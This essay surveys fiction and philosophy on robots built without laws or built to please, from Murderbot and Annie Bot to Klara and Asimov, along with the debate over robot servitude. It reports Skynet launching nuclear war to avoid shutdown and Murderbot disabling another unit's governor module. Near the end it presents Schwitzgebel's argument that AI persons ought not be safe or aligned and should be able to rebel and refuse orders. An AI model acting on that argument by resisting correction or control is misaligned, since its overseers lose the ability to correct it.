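Caliban has no built-in laws. According to a reader's review on Lysator, Leving designed him to discover his own and never meant him to leave the laboratory. But somebody attacks her, Caliban appears to be responsible, and he walks out into the city. He spends two days running from the police and repeatedly gives himself away by not knowing the Three Laws. He has to work out how to treat people by watching how they behave, while many of those he meets are hunting him.

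*Isaac Asimov's Caliban* is gentler than its publisher's blurb on Open Library, which promises a robot "without guilt or conscience". Caliban becomes a sympathetic character, and Publishers Weekly (1993) describes him as searching for an identity beyond being a servant. Allen named him after the enslaved islander in Shakespeare's *The Tempest*, who complains that learning his masters' language only taught him to curse, but the robot makes better use of what he learns.

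The novel comes close to a controlled experiment by putting ordinary robots, revised ones and Caliban on one planet. The ordinary robots do worse than one might expect. They can't harm anybody, but Inferno is dying around them while they fetch and carry. The Publishers Weekly reviewer regretted that Allen didn't look harder at how robots that may not injure people endanger them in the long run by making them dependent. This is a milder form of the humanoids' problem, and it supports Leving's decision to try something else. But Caliban isn't a fair test of life without laws. He is a single robot, and he spends his first days as a suspect, so the reader can't tell which of his actions come from lacking laws and which from being hunted by the police.

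### What the plots take for granted

The T-800, Murderbot and Caliban all turn out decent, but for different reasons.

| Machine | What it lacks or loses | What it still has | Where its decency seems to come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| The T-800 (extended version) | A block on some of its learning | Its directive to protect John | John's teaching |
| Murderbot | The threat of punishment | Its training, memories and human tissue | A character it already had |
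| Caliban | The Three Laws, from the start | A capable mind | His own observation of people |

Wells assumes that Murderbot had a good character all along and that the module only got in the way. If that is true of a machine, removing the control is safe and probably overdue. Murderbot's character may come from its human tissue, since the module exists to suppress impulses from that tissue. Murderbot objects to being divided into human and machine parts and calls itself "one whole confused entity". Either way, its example is weak evidence about a machine with no human parts.

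Cameron makes a more modest assumption. The T-800 learns good lessons because the adult John chose its directive before young John began to teach it, and because the boy objects to killing. With the same switch setting but a different directive, it might have become a better assassin. Skynet, another learning computer in *Terminator 2*, is such a case. Its makers put it in charge of bombers and a defence system. It became self-aware, and when they tried to switch it off, it started a nuclear war. The T-1000 may be another. Fans on TV Tropes report that in the novelization it can't be set to read-only and is always learning, and that Skynet hesitated to use it for that reason. Some of them think it learned cruelty.

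Allen asks the reader to accept the most, because nothing Caliban learns by watching people gives him a reason to care about them. He can find out what hurts them, what they value and how they expect others to treat them. Herbie knew more about people's feelings than Caliban ever could, but those feelings mattered to him only because the First Law required him to protect people from harm. A robot could study the people of Inferno, who give orders from morning to night, and conclude that it makes sense to give orders too. Caliban needs some other reason to care about people's suffering, and since Leving left out the laws, Allen has to give him one without saying so.

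All three authors also needed a hero. Wells would have struggled to sustain a series about a Murderbot that killed its clients in the first chapter. The decency of these machines shows that such a character is imaginable, but it isn't evidence of what happens when controls are removed. Radius also had free access to a library, and afterwards he wanted to be master over people.

Wells does include one machine whose future is open. Late in *Artificial Condition*, Murderbot disables the governor module of Tlacey's ComfortUnit for the sake of the four ComfortUnits who died at the mine. As Slocombe and Dennis observe, that is no evidence about this one. Murderbot tells it not to hurt anybody on the transit ring, the space station where they are, but cannot enforce even that. All Murderbot knows about the ComfortUnit's character is that it asked for help and had wanted to kill its owner.

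## What if the robot is built to want to please?

A manufacturer alarmed by Tlacey's ComfortUnit could leave out the governor module and build a robot that enjoys pleasing its owner. Nobody would have to punish the robot, because it would want to do what its owner liked. It would still be under a compulsion, but it would feel the compulsion as a desire and might never notice that somebody had chosen that desire for it.

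### A girlfriend who keeps score

Annie, the heroine of Sierra Greer's novel *Annie Bot* (2024), is a robot girlfriend. Her owner, Doug, bought her from a company called Stella-Handy around the time of his divorce and had her modeled on his ex-wife. *Romancing the Robot* (Lewis, 2025) explains that the company's robots, called Stellas, have one mode for housework, one for childcare and one, "Cuddle Bunny", for sex and affection. Doug mostly keeps Annie in Cuddle Bunny. He has also switched on her autodidactic mode, in which she learns from experience and makes some decisions herself.

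Greer told Slocum (2024), in the interview *Annie Bot*, that Doug owns Annie "specifically because she's programmed to please him". Scientific American's *A Sexbot Gains Sentience in an Eerie New Novel* describes how Annie watches Doug for flashes of displeasure and scores them from one to ten. Doug used to set her sex drive to four on weekdays and seven at weekends, but it now adjusts itself to his signals.

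She therefore learns by repeatedly trying something, reading Doug's face and posture, and seeing whether the score has risen or fallen. Autodidactic mode lets her make mistakes, but she judges which choices were mistakes by his mood.

It is hard to tell what pleases him. He tells his friend Roland that direct orders are "uncool" and that Annie needs room to learn, though earlier the same evening he complained about the dirty flat and told her to be quiet. He also dislikes it when she obeys at once, as if she had no choice, according to a passage in SuperSummary's *Annie Bot*. Like Herbie, she has to work out the wish behind an order, but she can't read minds, and she has to make what she does look like her own idea.

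In the opening pages, which Book of the Month's *Annie Bot* reprints, Annie has just come back from a tune-up and calls it degrading. She then realizes that this was the right thing to say, because Doug enjoys a degree of humiliation. She may also mean it, since a sad Stella she saw at the workshop still bothers her. Doug can't tell from her words whether she is complaining or flirting, and even a reader who knows her thoughts can't be quite sure.

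Roland asks Annie whether it bothers her that somebody owns her, and what would happen if Doug asked her to do something she didn't want to do. She answers that Stellas "always want to do what their owners ask them to do". Her circuits whir as she tries to understand the question. If her answer were true, the situation he describes could never arise.

At Annie's next tune-up, Doug asks the technician to take ten pounds off her and enlarge her breasts. Annie says she likes her body the way it is. The technician reminds her that Doug has just approved the changes and asks, "You don't want to displease him, do you?" He doesn't need to threaten her or override her controls, because she wants to please Doug more than she wants to keep her body as it is.

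### A week in her room

Annie's curiosity gives way most clearly after a magazine invites Doug to write a column for people training autodidactic Stellas. Annie suggests that he should feel flattered. Doug, who is ashamed of living with a robot, is furious that she has told him how to feel. He tells her to stand there and think about how she has made him feel, and shuts her in her room for a week.

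Annie can hear Doug through the wall with Delta, a second Stella he has bought. She is jealous, searches for advice and finds a large collection of articles about other Stellas. She would love to appear in it and would enjoy writing an article herself, but she knows that Doug would never allow it. According to SuperSummary, she is annoyed with herself for missing him even though he is angry with her. When he comes back, she apologises until he tells her to stop.

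She gave up on writing the article because she wanted Doug's approval more, and a week without his company had made that wish stronger. Her programming did not prevent her from wanting to write it.

Her curiosity now leads her to study programming, though Doug has told her not to. She decides that week that it is the only solution to her problems, and she learns that her brain is part ordinary processor and part neural network. Roland gave her the idea as part of a bargain to get her to sleep with him, telling her that people learn to build Stellas from online lessons and that she was clever enough to do the same. The problems she hopes to solve include Doug's anger and his evenings with Delta, so she is disobeying him partly to regain his approval.

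Later she disobeys him more seriously. Doug goes to Las Vegas without her and leaves a note about an appointment at Stella-Handy, and she concludes that he means to sell her or erase her memory. She runs away with Delta. On the road she feels "the ache that comes from disobeying him", but she keeps going. The third part of the test for this group of robots requires the compulsion to determine what the robot does, so Annie doesn't clearly pass. Her wish to please Doug wins most of the time, but it competes with her other wishes, much as an order competes with danger in Speedy's brain, and her fear of having her memory erased outweighs it.

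Doug finds her and takes her home. He makes her turn her sex drive up to ten, refuses to touch her and locks her in a closet for seven weeks, during which her battery dies. She understands that he has found a way to punish her, in a phrase Lewis quotes, "using her own body against her". Her desire for him gives Doug the kind of control that would otherwise require a separate device like Murderbot's module.

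### Doug's last order

After the closet, Doug takes Annie to couples therapy and things seem to improve. She reads all 783 of his books, finds few women among the authors, and borrows more from the library. Doug claims to be more pleased with this than he is. Her curiosity annoys him, and when she reads a book in French, he tells her not to flaunt her intelligence. Watching him with his friends, she notices that each of them talks like the main character in a novel. Annie has no life apart from Doug's, and she decides that this is what he likes about her.

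By then she is no longer sure she enjoys belonging to Doug. Learning has begun to change what she wants, although nobody has altered her settings. But when Doug gives her an identity card and a birth certificate and tells her she is free, she still feels she has to choose whatever he would like. He realises this and gives her one more command, that she no longer has to please anyone except herself and will never have to obey another order of this kind.

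She tells him that she wants the life he has planned for them, with children and a family Thanksgiving where she passes for human. Then she waits until he is asleep and leaves. Outside, she is angrier than she has ever been. She thinks that he had "funneled every impulse into serving him" and "made her rage impermissible".

That rage changes how the earlier chapters read. Annie had been lonely, jealous and humiliated, but she was usually quicker to blame herself than Doug. Anger at an owner is of little use to a robot that must please him, so her self-blame doesn't show that Doug treated her tolerably.

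Her interest in programming counts against the objection that she is independent only because Doug ordered her to please herself. She was studying it before that order, when Doug had forbidden it, and she means to go on afterwards. She heads for the house of Jacobson, the technician who used to service her, and plans to learn enough to free other Stellas. A wish that lasts through a change in her orders is more likely to be her own than one that begins with the new order.

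Doug also makes it unusually easy for Annie to see that something is wrong. A *Strange Horizons* essay on robot women quotes a *New Yorker* critic's complaint that he is "more caricature than character", and concedes that the complaint is fair. A kinder owner who praised her reading and never locked a door could have shaped her just as thoroughly, and she would have had much less reason to question it.

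### A robot who watches one child

Klara, who narrates Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun* (2021), mostly lives among people who are kind to her. She is an Artificial Friend, a robot that parents buy as a companion for a child. At first she is in a shop, where she studies the street more closely than the other robots do. When two taxi drivers fight, she tries to imagine herself and Rosa, the robot beside her, getting angry enough to damage each other. She thinks she must understand such things to help her child properly.

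At this point she doesn't have a child, but she is already curious about strangers and assumes that what she learns about them is for somebody else's benefit.

Klara isn't especially obedient, because her devotion to Josie, a girl she has barely met, is stronger than her wish to behave as the shop expects. Josie has promised to come back for her, so when another girl takes an interest, Klara behaves coldly until the girl gives up. The manager has to remind Klara that customers choose the robots, not the other way round.

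Josie does come back, and from then on Klara mainly studies Josie, who is seriously ill. She learns how Josie walks, what her moods mean and when to leave her alone. Josie's mother wants to use this knowledge if Josie dies. A man named Capaldi is building a body that looks like Josie's, and the mother wants Klara to live in it and carry on as Josie. Klara is willing to try, but she puts most of her effort into keeping Josie alive. Since she runs on sunlight, she believes the Sun can heal people too. She begs it to help Josie and gives up some of the fluid in her head to wreck a machine whose smoke hides the Sun.

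Klara's obedience directs her curiosity rather than overriding it. It is hard to find a scene in which she longs to know something and her duty forbids it. She thinks a great deal about what would make Josie lonely, but very little about what will happen to herself or why she should care about Josie so much. At the end, Josie has recovered and left for college, and Klara sits in a yard among discarded machines, going over her memories. She seems content. Her makers might consider this a success, but she would seem just as content if they had made her unable to mind her situation.

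There are good reasons not to see Klara as stunted. Parents and nurses can be just as single-minded about a sick child, and few people would call their love a defect. Her attention to Josie also teaches her something Capaldi has missed. He thinks everything in a person can be copied, but Klara comes to believe that the copy of Josie would have failed because what was special about Josie lay in the people who loved her. A robot with wider interests might not have watched Josie long enough to reach that conclusion.

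Late in the novel, Capaldi wants to open up Klara's "black box" and find out how she thinks. Walton, in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction*, finds this confused. Engineers call a machine-learning system a black box when nobody can easily say why it gives the answers it does, whereas Klara can explain herself and often does. This is true of her decisions, and she can say exactly why she asked the Sun for help. But her reasons always end with Josie's good, and they don't reveal how Josie came to matter more to her than anything else. Capaldi's examination might have helped explain that, but Josie's mother won't allow it.

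### A valet who wants nothing

Charles, the robot valet in Adrian Tchaikovsky's *Service Model* (2024), would say that none of this applies to him. He discovers that he has cut his master's throat while shaving him, and he doesn't know why. He loses his position and his name. As Uncharles, he sets off across a country where human society has collapsed, looking for another household that needs a valet.

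On the way Uncharles meets the Wonk, a human girl he takes for a faulty robot. She believes a virus has been giving robots free will, and she hopes the murder means he has caught it. He keeps telling her that he doesn't want anything. He has a list of tasks, and finding somebody to serve is one of them.

Uncharles could be right, since a machine can work through a list without caring how it turns out. But he carries on through one failure after another, and a human valet who did the same would seem to want a job badly. His makers may have given him the desire to serve but only words for tasks to describe it. The Wonk is looking for a wish that goes against his programming, so if his strongest wish is to look after somebody's clothes, she will keep overlooking it.

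Uncharles shows little curiosity about people for its own sake, so he is useful mainly for comparison, like Williamson's humanoids. The humanoids, though, were quite open about their purpose.

### Raising a mind or editing its rewards

Annie, Klara and Uncharles left the factory with most of their wants already set. In Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), a company called Blue Gamma tries to leave more of what its creations want to experience. It sells digients, digital creatures that live in a virtual world and can learn to talk. They start out knowing practically nothing. The company runs them at high speed for about a week, or months of their own time, while they learn to see and move. People then teach them language at normal speed. Gordon, in *Winsome Ghosts in the Machine*, connects this with Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to give a machine good sense organs and teach it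 English as one would teach a child.

The two main human characters work for Blue Gamma. Ana, a former zookeeper, trains the digients, and Derek designs their bodies. Ana later looks after a digient named Jax, who has the body of a small copper robot, and Derek looks after two panda digients, Marco and Polo.

Upbringing has a large effect. Marco and Polo have identical genomes, but Polo came second, treats Marco as an older brother, and has grown up more cautious. Upbringing can also go wrong. In a post Chiang includes from an owners' forum, a digient named Natasha hugs another who has fallen over and is crying, and her owner praises her lavishly. Natasha then pushes someone else over, hugs him and looks round for more praise. She has learned to want the wrong thing, but her owner sees it happen and has a chance to teach her better.

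As well as relying on experience, Blue Gamma breeds digients for temperament so that owners won't have to keep asserting their authority. Ana flags any digient that seems particularly resentful of her or the others, and the company leaves its genome out of the next generation. The developers also edit the digients' "reward map", which governs what they enjoy, so that they like many kinds of virtual food. The company then charges customers each time they make food.

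Building a robot to please can also take experience away from it. Just before the launch, a lion cub named Lolly repeats a swear word it learned from a trainer. One of the founders has all the digients rolled back three days, so they lose all memory of their first time rolling down a hill, which they had loved.

Later in the novella, Blue Gamma goes out of business, and most people move to a newer virtual world that can't run the digients. The remaining owners need a lot of money to adapt the digients to it. A company called Binary Desire offers to pay in exchange for copies of the digients, which it would sell as sexual partners. It would edit the copies' rewards so that they enjoyed sex and became attached to their customers. It wants these digients because years of upbringing have given them personalities that it can't produce quickly.

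One reason to accept Binary Desire's offer is the money, which would give the original digients a future among other digients and people. Binary Desire also argues that it wouldn't be forcing anybody, because the copies would like what they were doing, and that people don't choose what attracts them either.

Marco himself makes the best argument. In a passage quoted by Kara.Reviews' *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, Derek asks Marco whether it would be wrong for the company to change what he likes. Marco replies, "All things I like now, I like because Blue Gamma made me like," and sees nothing wrong with that. He doesn't mind being copied either, and suggests that one copy could become a corporation, which would let it make its own legal decisions, while another worked for Binary Desire.

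Ana and Derek's doubts begin with Marco's age. He has lived for years, but in many ways he is still a child, and he has no experience of sex or romance. He can understand what the company proposes without knowing what it would be like. The new desires would also suit the customers, whoever they turned out to be. And although Marco is the one who agrees, an altered copy of him will have to live with the result, and that copy will approve of the alteration because he has been altered.

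Marco is right that a wish isn't bad merely because it came from outside. If it were, people would have to give up most of their own. But his calm about it is weak evidence that Blue Gamma treated him well. The company spent generations weeding out digients that resented people, so it probably would never have sold one inclined to object to its makers. Marco would sound the same whether he had thought the question through or just had the easygoing temperament that Blue Gamma was selecting for.

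He also overlooks a difference between raising a digient and editing it. Marco got his tastes early and has lived with them for years, long enough to learn how they fit together and outgrow some. Binary Desire would add a powerful new desire to a finished personality all at once, and nobody, including Marco, would have the chance to notice it going wrong, as Natasha's owner did.

Ana faces a similar choice about her own mind. She can have a job training another company's digients if she wears a drug patch that will make her fond of them. She is an adult and knows what the patch will do, so she is in a better position to consent than Marco, but Derek still hates the idea. He accepts Binary Desire's offer for a copy of Marco, partly to spare her the patch and partly because he has come to think the decision is Marco's. Derek is in love with Ana, which makes him a poor judge of whether Marco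 is ready.

### Blocked wishes and shaped wishes

A machine has a blocked wish when it wants to do something and a compulsion stops it, as the module stopped Tlacey's ComfortUnit. It has a shaped wish when the compulsion influences what it wants, leaving no contrary wish to block. Klara's devotion to Josie is a shaped wish. One machine can have both. At the tune-up, Annie wants to keep her body as it is, but her shaped wish to please Doug blocks her.

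A machine can discover that a wish was blocked by comparing what it wanted with what it did. The ComfortUnit could do this, which is why it asked Murderbot for help. To discover that its makers shaped the wish itself, a machine would have to compare what it wants with what it would have wanted if it had been built differently, and it has no memory of that. It also has to judge the wish by its other wishes, which its makers may have shaped too. Annie couldn't use her anger as a clue until Doug's last order let her feel it.

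Observers also have trouble telling when a robot's wishes have been shaped. Blocked wishes tend to show in a robot's behavior, as with Speedy's circling or Herbie's silence. But a robot built to want to please does its work cheerfully, and if somebody asks whether it is happy, it says yes and means it, so a lie detector wouldn't help.

The observers closest to the robot may not be independent. Stella-Handy provides Annie with a "cousin" and a "best friend", artificial voices that phone her to chat. They are often kind and give her good advice. But Doug pays for them, and Greer told Slocum they were programmed to support Annie strictly as his girlfriend, so they "served to box her in".

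A robot's wish to please can't always be traced to someone who intended it. In Lester del Rey's "Helen O'Loy" (1938), which Strange Horizons discusses at length, two bachelors order a robot housekeeper. One of them, Dave, is too busy to answer her questions about the world, so he leaves her watching a travel programme. Love stories come on next, she goes on to read romantic novels, and by the time he gets home she is in love with him. He spends three hours trying to talk her out of it and fails. They marry, and when he dies she asks to be switched off so that she can die with him. Her curiosity led her, without Dave intending it, to the wish that took over her life.

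Copies of Annie would allow a better test. Stella-Handy pays Doug for a copy of her mind, which it plans to put into a thousand new Stellas after removing her memories of him. An executive assures him that "her obliging personality would be the same". The company could give half of them the command that Doug gave Annie at the end. If those Stellas left their owners while the others stayed and said they were happy, that would be strong evidence that the happiness came from the programming rather than the owners' charm. It still wouldn't show which group wanted what Annie really wants, if she really wants anything. Stella-Handy has little reason to run the test, because it is selling the obliging personality.

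## Is it wrong to build such a mind?

If Annie has a mind like a person's, then Stella-Handy makes and sells people, and most readers would call that slavery. Literary scholars have long used the word for fictional robots. Philosophers disagree about whether the term fits a robot that enjoys its work. One AI researcher has argued that robots should be slaves, though she now regrets putting it that way.

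### Why critics call the robots slaves

In *Enslaved Minds*, a chapter in a book on stories about AI, Dihal points out that in the past, people lived at ease by making an exploited underclass work for them. A machine that only supplies muscle can replace those workers without raising a moral problem, but one with mental faculties might have as good a reason to rebel as human slaves had. The chapter compares slave revolts in history with *R.U.R.*, Ridley Scott's film *Blade Runner* (1982) and Jo Walton's Thessaly trilogy (2014–2016). A revolt is good evidence that the rebels resent serving, but it can't settle whether it is wrong to build a robot like Sulla, who doesn't object to being sent to the dissecting room.

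LaGrandeur (2012), in *The Persistent Peril of the Artificial Slave*, pays more attention to the masters. He quotes Timothy Lenoir, who writes that the founders of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, wanted "a position of mastery and control" in an unpredictable postwar world. LaGrandeur doubts that such control is secure, and he describes experts who fear that networks built to serve people could begin to organise and copy themselves. In his book on artificial servants in early modern writing, he finds a similar mixture of joy at extending one's powers and anxiety about being displaced. This is evidence about what owners fear, but a Roman slave owner could fear a revolt without ever doubting his right to own people.

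Gregory Hampton, who teaches literature at Howard University, compares robots with slavery in America. According to Hendrick's *Review* of his 2015 book, he expects people to support intelligent machines with the same rhetoric that once made America reliant on slavery. He also finds three stereotypes of enslaved women in female robots: the Mammy, the Sapphire and the Jezebel. *Annie Bot*, published nine years later, fits his analysis rather well, since Annie's childcare mode recalls the Mammy and her Cuddle Bunny mode recalls the Jezebel.

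Hampton told Molinsky, host of the podcast *Imaginary Worlds*, that robot stories often follow the stages of a slave narrative, from birth and suffering to enlightenment and a plot to escape. His example is the film *Bicentennial Man*, in which a father tells his family that their new robot, Andrew, is property but that they must treat him like a person. Hampton sees the same contradiction in slave-owning households: "you say they're not human but depend on their humanity".

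Blum cites Asimov's wording as evidence. The old mining robot with "slave complexes" in "Runaround" answers "Yes, Master", and the title of another story, "Galley Slave", puns on the galley proofs that its robot corrects. He also compares the Three Laws to the laws that kept slaves subordinate. He thinks even the Third Law, which seems to protect the robot, puts it further under people's control.

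The phrase "slave complexes" shows that Asimov had the comparison with slavery in mind, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because Powell uses it for six outdated machines, not for Speedy. *The New Human* offers another reading, in which Asimov's robots evolve from simple thinkers into beings with something like a soul. This may be compatible with Blum's reading, since owning a robot would be most wrong if it had something like a soul.

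### Andrew asks a court for freedom

In Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), the story behind the film, Andrew is a household robot who seeks freedom by lawful means and always remains bound by the Three Laws. He has a gift for carpentry, and his owner lets him save some of what he earns. Years later, he offers the money for his freedom. The owner is outraged, but his daughter, Little Miss, takes Andrew's side. When her father doubts that a robot can understand freedom, she says she doesn't know what Andrew feels inside, but she doesn't know what her father feels either.

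In court, an attorney argues that the word "freedom" means nothing when applied to a robot. The judge asks Andrew what more he could do if he were free. Andrew says that he might do no more than he does now, but would do it "with greater joy". He also asks whether the judge would wish to be a slave. The judge rules that nobody may deny freedom to an object whose mind can understand it and want it.

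Little Miss assures her father that the Three Laws still bind Andrew. Andrew accepts this and asks whether people aren't bound by their laws too. But people can break theirs, as Andrew finds out when two young men realise that nobody owns him and start giving him orders. He knows that obeying will destroy him, but he can't refuse. Before the court freed him, the men would at least have been damaging somebody's property. The ruling removed that protection without giving him the power to refuse, and he survives only because George, a member of the family, threatens to send Andrew after the men.

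Andrew later writes a history of robots to explain how they feel about what has happened to them, and he acquires an organic body. People still won't accept him as human because they couldn't bear an immortal human, so he arranges an operation that will make his brain die. The Third Law should forbid this, but Andrew argues that letting his body live would mean "the death of my aspirations and desires", which he considers the greater death. He now counts his hopes as part of his "existence", and this lets him act on his own, unlike Herbie, whose wider idea of harm tied him more closely to other people's wishes.

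U.S. Robots considers Andrew an embarrassment. It blames the "generalized pathways" in his brain, makes its later robots more specialised, and plans a single vast brain to control several billion bodies, much like Central. Those bodies would have no minds of their own, so none of them would go to court to ask for freedom. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel notes in *Strange Intelligence* (2026) that individual rights require stable, countable persons, so it would be hard even to say who in such a network could ask to be free.

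### Elvex has a dream

In "Robot Dreams" (1986), the robot Elvex tells Susan Calvin that he has been dreaming. In his dream, the only law is that a robot must protect its own existence, with nothing about obeying or protecting people. A man appears and says, "Let my people go!", which is what Moses tells Pharaoh in the Bible. When Calvin presses Elvex about the man, he says that he was the man, and she destroys him without a court hearing.

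Elvex has disobeyed nobody, and he answers the question that leads to his death. Calvin has some reason to be afraid of him. She suspects that robots have an unconscious level that the laws don't control, and a robot who thinks he is a man could reason like the Georges, who concluded that robots were the human beings most worth obeying. But she kills him for what he dreamed, before he has tried to act on it. If he can want freedom, the laws were blocking that wish all along, and she couldn't have learned what he wanted from his good behaviour.

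Blum concludes from the two stories that slavery is "logically impossible", because a robot needs some notion of itself to follow the Third Law, and once it has one, it can ask why its existence should depend on somebody else's interests. That can't be right as stated, since slavery has existed for thousands of years. But his argument does show that the justification for slavery contradicts itself, because owners need servants who can judge and look after themselves, and then deny that there is anybody there doing the judging. Hampton makes a similar point about Andrew's household.

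Andrew wants freedom and Elvex dreams of it, so a reader can easily see what their owners are denying them. Klara never asks for freedom, so her story is harder to read as one about slavery.

### Servants that are not people

In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) would avoid the problem by never building anyone like Andrew. She uses "slaves" to mean "servants you own", not people you own. She argues that servants are useful as long as nobody is dehumanised, and that a robot can serve without being a person. She therefore thinks it is right to own robots but wrong to let people believe their robots are persons. She also thinks it would be wrong to build a robot that was owed a person's rights, and that nobody has to, because people decide, directly or indirectly, what every robot wants.

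Much of Bryson's argument concerns what people lose when they make this mistake. People have limited time and affection, and those who spend them on a robot may have less for friends. Institutions can also use robots to escape blame. Bryson compares blaming an armed robot for a killing with blaming only the privates, and not their commanders, for American soldiers' abuse of Iraqi detainees at Abu Ghraib prison.

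Bryson's worry began in the 1990s, when she was working on a humanoid robot and colleagues kept telling her that it would be unethical to unplug it. The robot didn't work. She described it to Molinsky as an armless torso with cameras for eyes. In *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, Schwitzgebel and Sebo propose that designers should make artificial beings arouse feelings that suit their real moral status, and her robot plainly aroused too much feeling. Bryson now regrets the word "slaves", because people took her to mean that it was all right for robots to be human as long as everyone treated them badly.

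Hampton told Molinsky that slave owners had also insisted that their slaves weren't human. Molinsky objected that robots literally aren't human, and he has a point, because the slave owners were wrong about their slaves. Hampton then gave a better argument, that treating a thing like a slave will change the owner even if the thing feels nothing. Bryson could accept this argument, since Molinsky reports that she thinks people should worry about why they want to treat robots badly.

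Her policy covers what manufacturers should avoid but offers little guidance if they fail. U.S. Robots never meant to build a robot like Andrew, and the judge still had to decide what to do with him. It may also be unclear whether a maker has failed. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) look for personhood in two capacities described by the philosopher John Rawls, a sense of justice and a conception of the good, rather than in the ability to feel. Andrew could make a strong case on those grounds even if nobody knew what he feels, but someone who thinks that moral standing depends on feeling would still be unsure.

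### A person who loves laundry

Steve Petersen accepts that robots could be people in every sense that matters morally, but he still thinks it could be acceptable to make them as servants. He first defended this view in *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), when the few philosophers who had discussed robot servitude mostly called it a new form of slavery. He defends making robots that enjoy their work, not forcing them to do it. Evolution gave people a rush of pleasure from a good meal or a baby's smile, and a designer could give a robot the same rush from the smell of clean, folded washing.

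Petersen (2011), in *Designing People to Serve*, imagines a "Person-o-Matic", a machine that makes people to order, and asks which buttons one may press. His case moves by small steps:

1. A couple may have a child. If the machine built the same sort of child from their DNA, it would be hard to say what was wrong with that.
2. A robot with a similar mind would matter just as much, because it makes no moral difference what a person is made of. Building one is therefore no worse than having a child.
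3. One may also make a person who dislikes tobacco or loves mathematics more than usual. Natural selection might produce such people one day, and nobody would think them less free.
4. The same is true of somebody whose greatest pleasure is making others happy.
5. It is also true of somebody who most enjoys helping human beings, or even the children of one particular family.

Petersen uses the example of a Labrador to answer the objection that a designed wish isn't really the robot's own. Breeders deliberately produced dogs that like fetching, but the dog itself wants to fetch, and fetching is part of a good life for it. He suspects that people confuse his robots with victims of brainwashing, whose earlier wishes somebody replaced. His robots could also think about their desires and resist them, as Gandhi resisted hunger.

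The last step is larger than it looks. Someone who loves making everyone happy would help robots too, and wouldn't have to value herself any less. A robot that cares only about human happiness has to disregard its own happiness and that of every other robot, even though, by step 2, robots matter as much as humans.

### The cow that wants to be eaten

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) make a similar point in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, using a scene from Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*. A talking cow comes to the table, recommends parts of its body and looks forward to killing itself for the diners. Arthur, a visitor from Earth, is horrified and decides on a green salad. His friends say it is better to eat an animal that consents.

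Although the cow isn't suffering, Schwitzgebel and Garza object that it considers its life worth less than the diners' meal, even though its mind is as good as theirs. They blame its makers, arguing that if an AI deserves the same moral consideration as a human being, its designers should make it able to appreciate its own value.

They also invent a robot butler, Robo-Jeeves, who would burn off his own legs to make his owner smile. He shares whatever political opinions his owner has and admires whatever his owner finds beautiful. If the owner changes his mind for no reason, Jeeves must too, and if the owner dies, most of what Jeeves wants has to be reorganised. Tchaikovsky's Uncharles is in roughly this position.

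Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, applies the argument to Klara. He finds it hard not to adore her, but calls her creation "a beautiful, pleasant atrocity" because she can't value herself as Josie's equal. Klara's self-harm is weaker evidence for this than her willingness to live on as a copy of Josie. She harms herself because she believes it will save Josie's life, and Schwitzgebel himself admires a soldier who dies to save a child, objecting only if the soldier would die to save the child's left hand. Living on as Josie would mean giving up being Klara to comfort Josie's mother.

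Petersen compares his robots with a person who likes washing dishes and gladly does it for a living. Schwitzgebel replies with the example of a real man, Cam, who has cleaned up the student cafeteria at his university since the 1980s. Cam enjoys the job, reads in the evenings and rides his motorcycle through the desert at weekends. Schwitzgebel would be happy to see a robot choose such a life. But that robot would leave if the job became unpleasant, and it wouldn't give up its motorcycle just because a human wanted it.

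Such a robot would be neither "safe" nor "aligned" as Schwitzgebel defines the words. People can rely on a safe AI not to act against human interests, and an aligned AI has goals that match theirs. He argues that a safe and aligned AI can't reject its designers' values or rebel against oppression. He also argues that any AI with human-like moral standing should be able to do both, so no AI with that standing should be safe and aligned.

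Andrew knows what he is worth and says so in front of a judge, but the Second Law still leaves him helpless when two strangers give him orders. By Schwitzgebel's argument, his makers would have to give him the power to refuse orders as well as self-respect.

### Does it matter who chose the wish?

In his best argument, Petersen supposes that natural selection produced people who loved helping others above all else, and that the Person-o-Matic then built an exact copy of one of them. He argues that it would be odd to call the original free and the copy unfree, since the two would think and feel exactly alike. Marco makes a simpler version of this argument when he says that Blue Gamma gave him all his likes.

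Schwitzgebel and Garza compare two imaginary space probes. Sun Probe wakes up in orbit already longing to fly into the sun, collect data and die, and it sets off at once. Second Probe grows up with robot parents, goes to school, changes its mind about many things and eventually chooses the same mission. By then the two might differ only in their memories. Schwitzgebel and Garza believe Second Probe's choice is more its own, because it had time to consider other lives. They would therefore give any AI that can reflect on its values a long time to explore and perhaps change them.

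Petersen could reply that somebody chose Second Probe's parents and school too. If its makers knew that nearly every graduate of that school would fly into the sun, its years of reflection would look like a formality. This reply seems right, though limited, because an upbringing makes a wish more one's own only if the wish could have turned out differently.

The duplicate argument doesn't help Robo-Jeeves, though. If natural selection had produced him, he would still wrongly think that his legs mattered less than somebody's smile. Schwitzgebel says that a failure of self-respect is a flaw whether somebody is born with it or learns it. He also mentions another philosopher, Chomanski, who objects that making servile beings is manipulative. Manipulation is a fault in the maker, so it would remain even if the copy were identical to somebody who hadn't been manipulated.

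Designed wishes are suspect less because somebody designed them than because the designer may have left out wishes that conflict with them. Evolution gave people many desires that often conflict, and parents add more, so most people have some wish that they can use to criticise another. A company that sells servants has good reason to remove any desire that might annoy a customer, as Blue Gamma did. Petersen's robots can reason their way out of a craving, as Gandhi did, but Gandhi cared about other things more than food, and a robot designed to please customers might not.

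Petersen could agree to let his laundry robot keep those other wishes. It would then love laundry but also be able to get bored, take offence and leave, and he and Schwitzgebel would have little left to disagree about. The manufacturer would object, because it could no longer promise customers that the robot would do the washing.

The manufacturer also can't excuse itself by saying that the robot would otherwise not exist. Schwitzgebel imagines parents who agree to have a child only if they can give it a happy life and then painlessly kill it at nine. The child might prefer nine good years to none, but the parents would still be doing wrong. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) had already argued in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that people would probably owe their creations more than they owe strangers, because they brought them into existence. Mossakowski and Grass (2026)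 likewise suggest raising a human-level AI as parents raise a child, gradually giving up control until it becomes independent.

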